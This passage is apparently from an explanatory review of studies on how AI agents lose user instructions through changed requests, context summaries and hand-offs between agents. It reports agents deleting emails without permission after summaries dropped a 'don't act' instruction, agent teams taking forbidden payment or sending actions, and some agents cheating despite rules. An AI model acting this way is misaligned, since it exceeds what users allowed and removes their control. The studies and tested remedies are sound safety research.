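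Conversations with more changes are also longer, and models often do worse in long conversations. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then added messages confirming that nothing had changed, until the conversation was as long as the one with changes. Counting partial marks, the model averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the long conversation without changes and 0.469 in the one with changes. Length therefore accounts for about a seventh of the total loss, at least for this model. On the maths questions, however, the long conversation without changes lowered scores just as much as the one with changes.

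Obeying old instructions accounts for only part of the remaining loss. When the user withdrew something, the agents often left it out. On function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to accept the new value but put it in the wrong place. The benchmark shows that models are bad at working out a request that has changed, but it is less informative about how often they stick to the old one.

Restating the whole request after changing several details may help. In a separate set of tasks where Qwen3.5-122B used tools for jobs such as arranging deliveries, it averaged 0.594 when the user changed the request during the conversation, 0.720 when the user also repeated the final request at the end, and 0.697 when the request never changed.

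### Conditions that disappear in summaries and hand-offs

On a long task, the conversation eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. The coding tool then has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. From then on, the agent is working from its own rewrite of the user's instructions, and the user seldom reads that rewrite.

The best direct evidence on what these rewrites lose comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They took 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, extracted 269 instructions that the programmers had given, and had a model check whether each one survived in the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% overall, but the type of instruction made a large difference:

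| Type of instruction | Dropped from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by rereading the files it wrote, but it can't tell from a file that the user asked it not to touch that file.

In a second test, agents had to recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, because each summary builds on the one before. The summarising prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The choice of model made a large difference, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51. The loss can easily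 go unnoticed in task scores, since losing a rule doesn't necessarily make the program worse.

The study doesn't show what agents in the real sessions did after losing an instruction. In the cheating test, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain the cheating.

An experiment with email shows that an agent can break an instruction after its conversation is summarised. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of those sessions, and in 28 of the 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The model, gpt-oss-120b, is weaker than the leading models.

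Agents also rewrite instructions when they delegate. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, for example by asking for a batch of payments but requiring approval before anyone sent it. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the team weakened or lost the restriction in 44.7% of runs. 92% of these failures occurred at the first hand-off, when the lead agent restated the task. Sol still rarely took a forbidden action. But when it led a hierarchy of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, the team took forbidden actions in 24.9% of runs, compared with 1.0% when Sol did all the work. These weren't coding tasks, but coding tools delegate in much the same way.

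A condition can also stay in the text but lose its force. In one example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a missing security approval was described as "a formality" in the hand-off, and the next agent sent the document. Sun and colleagues designed some of the hand-offs to encourage this, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary work. The repairs they tested are more useful. Without a repair, agents chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Naming the missing approval lowered this only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit label that the action must stop lowered it to zero.

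*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, with general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. After a summary, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules and by 6 for the general norms, which models tend to follow without being told. Agents that lose a local rule fall back on their general habits, so the instructions most at risk are those only the stakeholder could have supplied.

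Two remedies do not rely on the summary. Xu and colleagues checked each action against the user's original request, which reduced forbidden actions in every team and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy conditions from the user's messages into a separate list and attached the list to every summary. The model captured over 90% of the conditions. Such a list needs a reliable way to remove conditions the user withdraws, or the agent will keep obeying them.
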